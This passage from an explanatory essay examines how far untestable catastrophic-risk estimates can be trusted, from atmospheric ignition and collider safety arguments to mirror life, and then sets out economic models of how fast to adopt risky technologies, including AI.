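In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input at a time across its plausible range and sees how much the result changes. The microbe company's estimate, including the mutation, was a 0.69% chance of permanent spread. Suppose the company's engineers think each input could be anywhere in the following ranges.

| Input | Plausible range | Risk at the low end | Risk at the high end |
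|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an escape | 5% to 20% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| Chance that the sensors miss it | 10% to 40% | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Chance that the clean-up fails | 5% to 20% | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Share of escapes with the mutation | 0.1% to 20% | 0.21% | 2.2% |

If the company would cancel the project at a risk above 1%, better figures for escapes or the mutation could change its decision, but better figures for the sensors or the clean-up alone would not. The company should start with the mutation, because it can study that in a laboratory but may not learn the true escape rate until it has run the tank for years.

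The best next step can change once the first result is known. If the mutation affected only 0.1% of escapes, varying the sensor estimate across its plausible range would move the risk between 0.11% and 0.41%, a factor of almost four instead of about one and a half. An analyst who changes inputs one at a time from a single starting point can miss this. Jackson and colleagues suggest also using Shapley values, which divide the change in the result among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the analyst could change them.

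Uncertain inputs also affect how people should read the overall estimate. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If a disaster needs three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But in seven of the eight equally likely combinations, the risk is below 5%, and in the eighth it is 86%.

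Someone who had to decide immediately would still have to use the average, because they could not tell which combination was correct. But if they could first measure even one step, and found that its probability was 5%, they would know that the risk was below 5%. People can therefore judge whether further research is worth doing better from a range of possible risks than from a single figure.

A sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as its input ranges, which experts tend to make too narrow. If the company's engineers had been sure that between 4% and 6% of escapes carried the mutation, the risk would have ranged only from 0.59% to 0.79%. The mutation would have looked less important than the sensors, so the company would have spent its money on testing the sensors again.

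## How far can a risk estimate be trusted when it can never be tested?

If the microbe company's engineers set their ranges too narrowly, they could discover the mistake by testing more strains. NASA's managers learned from the loss of two shuttles that they had badly underestimated the Shuttle's risk. But suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth at one in a billion. Nobody can repeat the experiment often enough to check that figure, and if the Earth were destroyed, nobody would be left to correct it. Physicists have had to rely on reasoning that they could not test this way before the first atomic explosion and before switching on new particle colliders. Their conclusions seem to have been right, but it is less clear how confident they should have been beforehand.

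### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton concluded that summer that they needed experiments to be sure. Physicists still had no such measurements in July 1945, when they exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test.

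A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in a classified report, which may not match exactly what the physicists had worked out before the test. They compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to hot air, while electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The ratio of these rates is what they called the safety factor:

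safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

If this is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

Since they did not know the fusion rate, they deliberately exaggerated it. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even so, the safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures. It fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

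A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin when the whole atmosphere is at stake, but a nuclear explosion heats the air only to some millions of degrees, far below the temperature where the margin is that thin. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air at once, because a small ball of hot air would lose its energy before the reaction could spread. The three physicists estimated the necessary radius at about 57 metres. Heating that much air to the temperature at which the margin was thinnest would have taken more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

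They still did not claim certainty. In the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that the energy losses "always" exceed the gains, but only that a chain reaction is not "likely" to start. At the end they mentioned a distant possibility of the air burning in some more complicated way, and they called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

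They gave no probability of disaster, but Compton apparently did. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large (Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). If the energy argument is right, the air cannot ignite at all, so Compton's figure only makes sense as a measure of his doubt about the argument, which nobody had tried to calculate.

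Later work supported the physicists. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

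### A reaction left out

American bomb designers seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and thought the yield would fall between 4 and 8, but it was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had applied a sound theory to an incomplete list of reactions, leaving out a reaction of one form, lithium-7, that turned out to supply most of the energy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, stress that the designers understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high.

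An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but not one in the thousands. The two calculations also had different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate figure possible, so their error could have gone in either direction. Teller's group wanted a limit, so they assumed the more dangerous case whenever they were unsure.

But pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in what the analysts thought to include. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report also left out a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction could not have set the air alight, so the report's conclusion still held, but the analysts could not have known that nothing else they had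 left out would undermine it.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and makes them collide. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. One fear was vacuum decay, and another was that the machines would make a black hole that swallowed the planet. The third involved strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might be more stable than the ordinary kind. If a collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, the lump might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth.

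Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt that such strangelets exist, but they did not understand strange matter well, so they turned to an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should have seen the results.

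This argument works only if natural collisions resemble artificial ones in the ways that matter, and one important difference is the speed of what they produce. When a cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary nucleus, the products keep moving forward at great speed and may break up or pass straight through the Moon. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so their momentum largely cancels and the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

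In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz filled this gap by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Some of these would also leave slow strangelets, which would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, which limits how readily a collider could make a dangerous strangelet.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the safety case also had to allow for the anthropic shadow, and their corrected version put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a demonstrated flaw in a safety argument under which RHIC had already run for five years. But if Thomas is right that there is no anthropic shadow, the correction was flawed. Experts still disagreed about this step almost twenty years later, so giving it a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong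 would have been rash.

The argument that colliders posed no danger from black holes changed more often. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), describes how physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might, on certain assumptions. A group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this process, and a year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

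CERN then commissioned further work, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an argument in three stages. They first showed that several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If those theories are all wrong, a dangerous black hole must also be able to lose its electric charge, because cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth would have stopped them. Even if black holes did lose their charge without decaying, which would be odd, some would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before its natural end. Any that grew faster would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers have observed that such stars last a very long time.

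Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the researchers were working towards a conclusion they had already reached. A kinder interpretation is that physicists found flaws in their arguments and replaced those arguments with better ones. The 2008 argument is certainly much stronger than the 1999 assurance, but that assurance also came from experts and lasted only two years.

### Kent and the 120 deaths

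The cosmic-ray argument cannot show that the risk is zero. Like the rule of three, it gives an upper bound. Dar and his colleagues found that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the number of people alive at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

He thought it obvious that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that, because people are usually averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain. A second group, led by Wit Busza, offered several bounds, the most cautious of which was 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

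Both groups had also misinterpreted their own results. Dar and his colleagues claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years, and

5 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1,

so over that time their bound excludes nothing. In their first draft, Busza's group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the destruction of the Earth as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, and stressed that they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the strength of the earlier version.

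De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent agreed that a bound is not an estimate, if that was De Rújula's point, and accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But a bound meant to reassure people by itself should be low enough that they would accept a risk of that size.

Kent looked for a suitable limit in British rules on nuclear waste, which would not accept a chance above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. The equivalent limit for an accident that killed everyone would be

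10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Counting the loss of future generations would lower the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²². Critics objected that this limit ignores the benefits of research, and that the Earth already faces a yearly chance of about 10⁻⁸ of being hit by an asteroid ten kilometres across. Kent accepted that benefits might justify a risk, but not that they could make it negligible. A more awkward problem is that hardly any argument could establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

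### When the argument may be wrong

The authors of a risk assessment can calculate only how likely a disaster is if their reasoning is correct. Ord and colleagues make this explicit by writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then

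10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report's authors refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%.

With the same doubts about the argument, the correction makes almost no difference to larger risks.

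| Risk given in the report | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Just under 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

The bottom row applies to reports that call a disaster impossible, as many physicists did with the ignition of the atmosphere.

Doubt about an argument can either raise or lower the risk estimate it supports. It raises an estimate of one in a billion, because that number can hardly fall any further, and it lowers a very high estimate.

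### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds, which they illustrate with the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is the account of gravity, whether Newton's or Einstein's. The model applies it to this asteroid, so it includes the positions and masses of the bodies involved and the decision about which other planets to leave out. The calculation turns the model into a number. If T, M and C stand for each of these being good enough for the purpose, then

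P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Newton's theory is not exactly true, but it would pass this test for most asteroids. If someone were 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculation, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 2%.

Theories do fail. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could not have accounted for radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth, because nobody had discovered it yet. Castle Bravo, by contrast, was a failure of the model, because its designers could in principle have included the missing reaction.

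Mistakes in calculation are the most mundane kind of error and probably the most common. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts have a lower error rate, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than 100,000 times the risk they reported.

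Most arithmetic errors would not turn a safe experiment into a deadly one, though, because the main reasons for thinking it safe would remain. A false theory might remove all of those reasons at once. Suppose the calculation has a 1% chance of containing an error, which would make the risk of disaster one in a million. Suppose also that the theory has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which would make the risk one in a thousand. The possible calculation error adds 10⁻⁸ to the total risk and the possible theory error adds 10⁻⁶, so the less likely flaw adds a hundred times as much. Reviewers who mostly check arithmetic may be looking for the errors that are easiest to find rather than those that add most to the risk.

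### Two numbers nobody knows

The reader who arrived at one in a million had to guess both the chance of a flaw and the danger if there was one. Retraction rates give some idea of the chance of a flaw. Journals have retracted about 6 in 100,000 medical papers, and one statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks too low, although physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

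Readers have almost no basis for estimating the second number. Someone who guessed 1 in 100 for both numbers would get a total risk of 1 in 10,000, while someone who guessed 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would add only 1 in a billion to the reported figure. The formula can therefore produce very different answers from the same report, so it would be a mistake to treat one in a million as an improved estimate for any real experiment.

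It is safer to use the formula to work backwards from the risk people would accept. Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's latest safety report should not be the final word.

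A physicist could answer that 0.15% is far too high. If one safety report were wrong, the rest of physics would still be sound, and scientists have begun thousands of unprecedented experiments without ending the world. By the rule of three, about 2,000 comparable experiments would support a bound of 0.15%, and the true figure for the LHC was probably much lower still. But somebody has to show that the earlier experiments were comparable, and that argument could also be flawed.

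Anyone who leaves out the two numbers and takes the reported figure at face value is still guessing, because they have assumed that the product of the two numbers is zero. Using the formula would not rule out every action, though Wildavsky might have feared it would. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which they might destroy the world.

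Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should simply believe the report, the estimate becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### Mirror life

Scientists in the collider debate used models to argue that a feared experiment was safe, but biologists have recently used models to argue that creating a mirror bacterium, which nobody can yet do, would be too dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people,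 animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. It might also have few natural enemies, so it could spread widely and be impossible to recall.

No accident or near miss prompted the warning. The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. These researchers were arguing against their own research interests, so Johnson's suspicion about CERN's physicists does not apply to them in the same way.

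Critics doubted both the danger and the urgency. A mirror organism might struggle to find food it could use, and it would compete with bacteria that have had billions of years to adapt. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to prohibiting the transistor out of worry about computer crime decades later. Other researchers worried that restrictions would spread to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues did not want to stop research on those molecules.

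Doubt about the argument has a smaller effect here than it did with the colliders. Suppose, with invented figures, that the argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe if a mirror bacterium escapes. A sceptic thinks that the argument is 40% likely to be flawed, and that the risk is only 1% if it is. The sceptic's overall figure is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 30%.

Allowing for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the collider report's argument was wrong multiplied its risk estimate by a thousand. Allowing for a 40% chance of error in the argument about mirror bacteria lowers the estimated risk by less than half. A sceptic would have to be almost certain that this argument is wrong to conclude that making a mirror bacterium would be acceptably safe.

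The recommendation is a clear case of trial without error, which Wildavsky opposed, but following it seems to sacrifice little, at least for now, because chemists can pursue most of the expected benefits with nonliving mirror molecules. They can also use those molecules to test parts of the argument. A ban would sacrifice more if it covered the early steps towards a mirror cell, since some of them are useful for other purposes.

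Scientific bodies have mostly supported caution. In February 2025, scientists met in California to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and many called for mirror life not to be created. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers also met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September and discussed which research leading up to a mirror cell should be off limits. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on threats to humanity, but noted that governments had not agreed on a plan to deal with it. Restraint therefore still depends largely on scientists choosing not to do the work.

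### Making an untestable estimate more trustworthy

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance that a single mistake will be fatal. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, as long as they share no assumption that could defeat both. Kent noticed this problem at RHIC, where the bounds from astronomy were supposed to back up the theoretical arguments but themselves relied on some theory. Giddings and Mangano did better, because their evidence from white dwarfs does not depend on Hawking radiation being real.

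Repeated checks can share a weakness too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet assemblies burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces. Engineers had reviewed the design four times between 1998 and 2002. If the reviews had been independent and each had a 90% chance of finding the fault, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 cases. The reviewers much more likely made the same assumptions as the designers, and a fifth review of the same kind might also have missed the fault.

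People who want to find a mistake are more likely to question such assumptions. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* treats even a one-in-a-million chance of error as alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake, and recommends appointing a devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two should criticise each other's work over several rounds. Such criticism can work, as when Kent's objections to the RHIC bounds persuaded one of the two groups to withdraw its claims. But Kent was a volunteer, and he objected after the groups had published their reassurances.

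It may be hard to find qualified opponents who have nothing to gain or lose. According to Johnson, CERN claims that half of the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, said in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and that their result was a "foregone conclusion". He thought the cosmic-ray argument answered every new worry, and he may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who is already sure of the answer is less likely to find a mistake. Kent therefore wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before any particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

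People can also test some estimates indirectly. If a model predicts small accidents as well as the final disaster, they can compare its predictions with the small accidents that happen. This would not work for vacuum decay, which has no smaller version to count.

The best evidence about the colliders came from similar collisions that had already happened in nature, on a scale no laboratory could match. Physicists still had to show that the natural collisions were similar enough. This took several attempts, each of which replaced some theory with observation. Biologists have no equivalent evidence for mirror life. Life has existed on Earth for more than three billion years, and nobody has found a mirror bacterium. Such organisms may have arisen and been unable to compete, which would be reassuring. But evolution works through small changes, and there may be no series of small changes that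 leads from an ordinary cell to its mirror image, in which case mirror bacteria never arose.

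## How fast should a society proceed when trying and waiting both teach?

Society loses little if researchers hold off making mirror bacteria, but it gives up more by delaying most other technologies because people go without their benefits. The delay makes people safer only if they use it to learn or prepare. A small trial may teach them more than waiting would, but the trial itself could cause the harm they want to avoid.

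### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Someone who builds this year cannot restore the land next year if it turns out to have been worth more wild, but someone who waits can still build. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits of building, and ignores what people might learn later, will therefore build too readily. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and even a planner who is not averse to risk should count it.

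Suppose a society can adopt a technology now or one period later, and cannot reverse the decision. There is a 90% chance that the technology is safe, in which case it pays 1 in each period of use. Otherwise it is dangerous, pays nothing, and costs 20, once. Over two periods, adopting now is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

A society that had to decide immediately and for good would reject the technology. But if a period of research will show whether it is dangerous, the society can wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth

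0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 0.9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 2. That comparison stays the same if the technology would be useful for longer. Over ten periods, adopting now is worth 7 and waiting for the answer is worth 8.1. Waiting can therefore be right even for a technology that already looks worth adopting.

Waiting is the better choice only if the research is likely enough to succeed. If the research finds nothing, the society faces the same gamble with one period fewer to enjoy the benefits, and the value falls from 7 to 6.1. If the research has a probability q of giving the answer, waiting is worth 6.1 + 2q, which is more than 7 only if q is above 45%.

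### When only a trial teaches

Research may be unable to settle the question without a trial. Suppose the society can run a pilot at a tenth of full scale in the first period, and that the pilot will reveal whether the technology is dangerous. If the harm scales with size, a dangerous pilot costs 2 instead of 20, and the plan is worth

0.9 × (0.1 + 1) − 0.1 × 2 = 0.79.

If even a pilot can cause the whole loss, the plan is worth

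0.9 × (0.1 + 1) − 0.1 × 20 = −1.01.

| Choice | Expected value over two periods |
|---|---|
| Wait for research that gives the answer | 0.9 |
| Run a pilot, if harm scales with size | 0.79 |
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Adopt fully now | −0.2 |
| Run a pilot, if it can cause the whole loss | −1.01 |

A pilot that can cause the whole loss is worse than adopting fully now, since it carries the same risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit. People who favour gradual deployment and people who demand proof of safety first could therefore agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much harm a small trial could do. A chemical plant a tenth of the usual size can release roughly a tenth of the poison, but a microbe that reproduces could spread just as far from a small tank as from a large one.

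A pilot can make sense even if harm does not scale exactly. If waiting teaches nothing, this pilot is better than never adopting as long as it would cause less than about half of the full loss. If waiting would teach as much as the pilot, the pilot is the better choice only if it would cause less than 4.5% of the full loss.

The pilot also has to be informative. If it exposed a dangerous technology only half the time, the chance of danger after a clean pilot would still be about 5%, and adopting the technology for the one remaining period would lose about 0.1 on average. The society would then reject the technology whatever the pilot's result, so it would have taken a risk for information that could not change its decision.

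### Learning with time and learning through use

Economists have built more detailed models of this choice, which differ mainly in what they assume about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a random time, and each sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. Everyone has the same information and becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster.

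Learning in this model depends only on time. The disaster would show itself just as soon if few sectors had adopted the technology, so caution never slows learning down. Put simply, a sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds

P(disaster ahead) × yearly rate of arrival × P(cannot switch back) × loss from being stuck.

If these first three figures are 10%, 20% and 50%, their product is 1%, so a sector should switch only if the loss from getting stuck would be less than 100 times its yearly gain. After five years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to 3.9%, and the limit rises to about 255 times the yearly gain. After ten years, the limit is about 675 times. Sectors where the technology could do little harm therefore switch first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

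Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so rapid improvement raises the potential loss. It also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay matters less. For a while, the appeal of a much better technology can outweigh these reasons for going slowly. In the model, private firms tend to adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with different taxes for each sector, or improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

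In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses the term "lab learning" for learning that needs only time, and doubts that it fits AI. In his model, people discover harms only through use, and they are more likely to notice them when AI is used more widely. The public and the regulator again have the same information.

Suppose that full adoption pays 1 per period, that it also does 3 of damage per period if the technology is harmful, and that the chance of this is 35%. Each period of adoption then loses 0.05 on average, so a society that could learn nothing would stay away. But in Gans's model, one period of full adoption is certain to reveal any harm. If the society can then withdraw the technology, trying it for one period and keeping it only if it is harmless is worth

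−0.05 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.60.

The society should adopt the technology everywhere at once, because a cautious start would only delay learning about it. But if the society cannot withdraw the technology, it will be stuck with however much it has adopted. With the same figures, the best level of adoption in the first period then drops to a little under a half and the plan is worth only about 0.10, so irreversibility weakens the case for trying but does not remove it.

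This result assumes a second period in which people can respond. Gans is mostly concerned with harms like those of earlier information technologies, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and the assumption is reasonable for those. The economy also survives the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and they acknowledge that their way of valuing damage may not hold for existential risk. Neither model therefore shows how fast to approach a critical try, but both give reasons to ask where the evidence will come from before arguing about speed.

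### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people as learning both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. These two sources of information can depend on each other, because a later discovery may change how people interpret an earlier trial. In the model, the level of the technology can rise but never fall, and the firm that controls it learns at least as much as the regulator.

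The firm also has different interests, since it either captures more of the gains than society does or suffers less of the harm. In the first example, imagine a firm that would bear only a tenth of the loss of 20. For the firm, adopting now is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6,

while waiting is worth 0.9. It would go ahead when society would do better to wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee against such a firm. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology by each date if it were in charge, using only its own information. It forbids the firm to go further, lets it go slower without penalty, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. If the firm holds back even though it has more to gain or less to lose than society, its caution also benefits society. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't,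 and society does as well as it would have if the regulator had run the technology itself.

If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only policy that has that guarantee and that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. A company that suspects a regulator will change the rules might speed up or slow down to influence the rules.

| Model | What teaches | Who learns | Can people go back? | Best policy |
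|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Everyone equally | Each sector may be stuck after a disaster | Start slowly, then speed up |
| Gans | Use | Everyone equally | Yes in one version, no in the other | If reversible, adopt fully or not at all; if irreversible, often adopt partly |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | The firm, at least as much as the regulator | No | Cap the pace and revise the cap |

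The guarantee depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator who wrongly believes that harm grows with scale may set the cap above the level at which the whole loss can occur, and the firm could then cause a disaster without exceeding the cap. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology. The model contains only one firm, so it does not cover what happens when there is a rival the regulator cannot control.

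Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to study it. They can include this in the model by giving a dangerous technology some chance of becoming safe in each period, which is smaller at larger scales. Delay may then be worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the original technology was dangerous.

### Precaution and its rivals

When nobody has good evidence, the burden of proof can decide the question. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version fits well with option value. Stricter versions require proof of safety first, which is the "trial without error" that Wildavsky opposed. In the first example, the strict rule gives the right answer if research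 can settle the question or if a pilot could cause the whole loss. But if harm scales with size and only a pilot can provide the evidence, it forbids the only worthwhile plan.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It holds that the freedom to innovate is valuable in itself and that people who want restrictions must justify them, counting the benefits that would be lost. Restrictions must also be proportionate to the likely harm. This is sensible for a technology whose failures are small and reversible, but it works badly when the evidence for a restriction can come only from the disaster the restriction is meant to prevent.

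In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust estimates of extinction risk, argue for resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Harms would then appear in stages, and people would have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour better defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

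Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how quickly people put AI to use, so faster development does not directly refute it. But a developer can use a new model to build its successor without waiting for hospitals and banks to adapt. If the main danger arises inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that better defences would still help, whichever view of AI's speed is right.

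*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor had convened, drew lessons from earlier technologies. Early design choices for the internet became hard to change once so much depended on them. Tobacco companies knew their products were harmful and hid it, and oil companies had good forecasts of global warming long before the public debate reflected them. The report concluded that developers should disclose more, that outsiders should check their claims, and that governments should collect reports of incidents. It also pointed out that people can predict the enormous harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

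In the tobacco case, the firms learned more than the regulator and did not slow down. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, society would still have done as well as the regulator's knowledge allowed, but the regulator knew too little. It could have set a better limit if the firms had disclosed what they knew.

Governments also have to build the capacity to act before they need it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, argues that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. Waiting to regulate can therefore leave a government with fewer options, even though it seems to preserve them.

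### Pacing and safety cases

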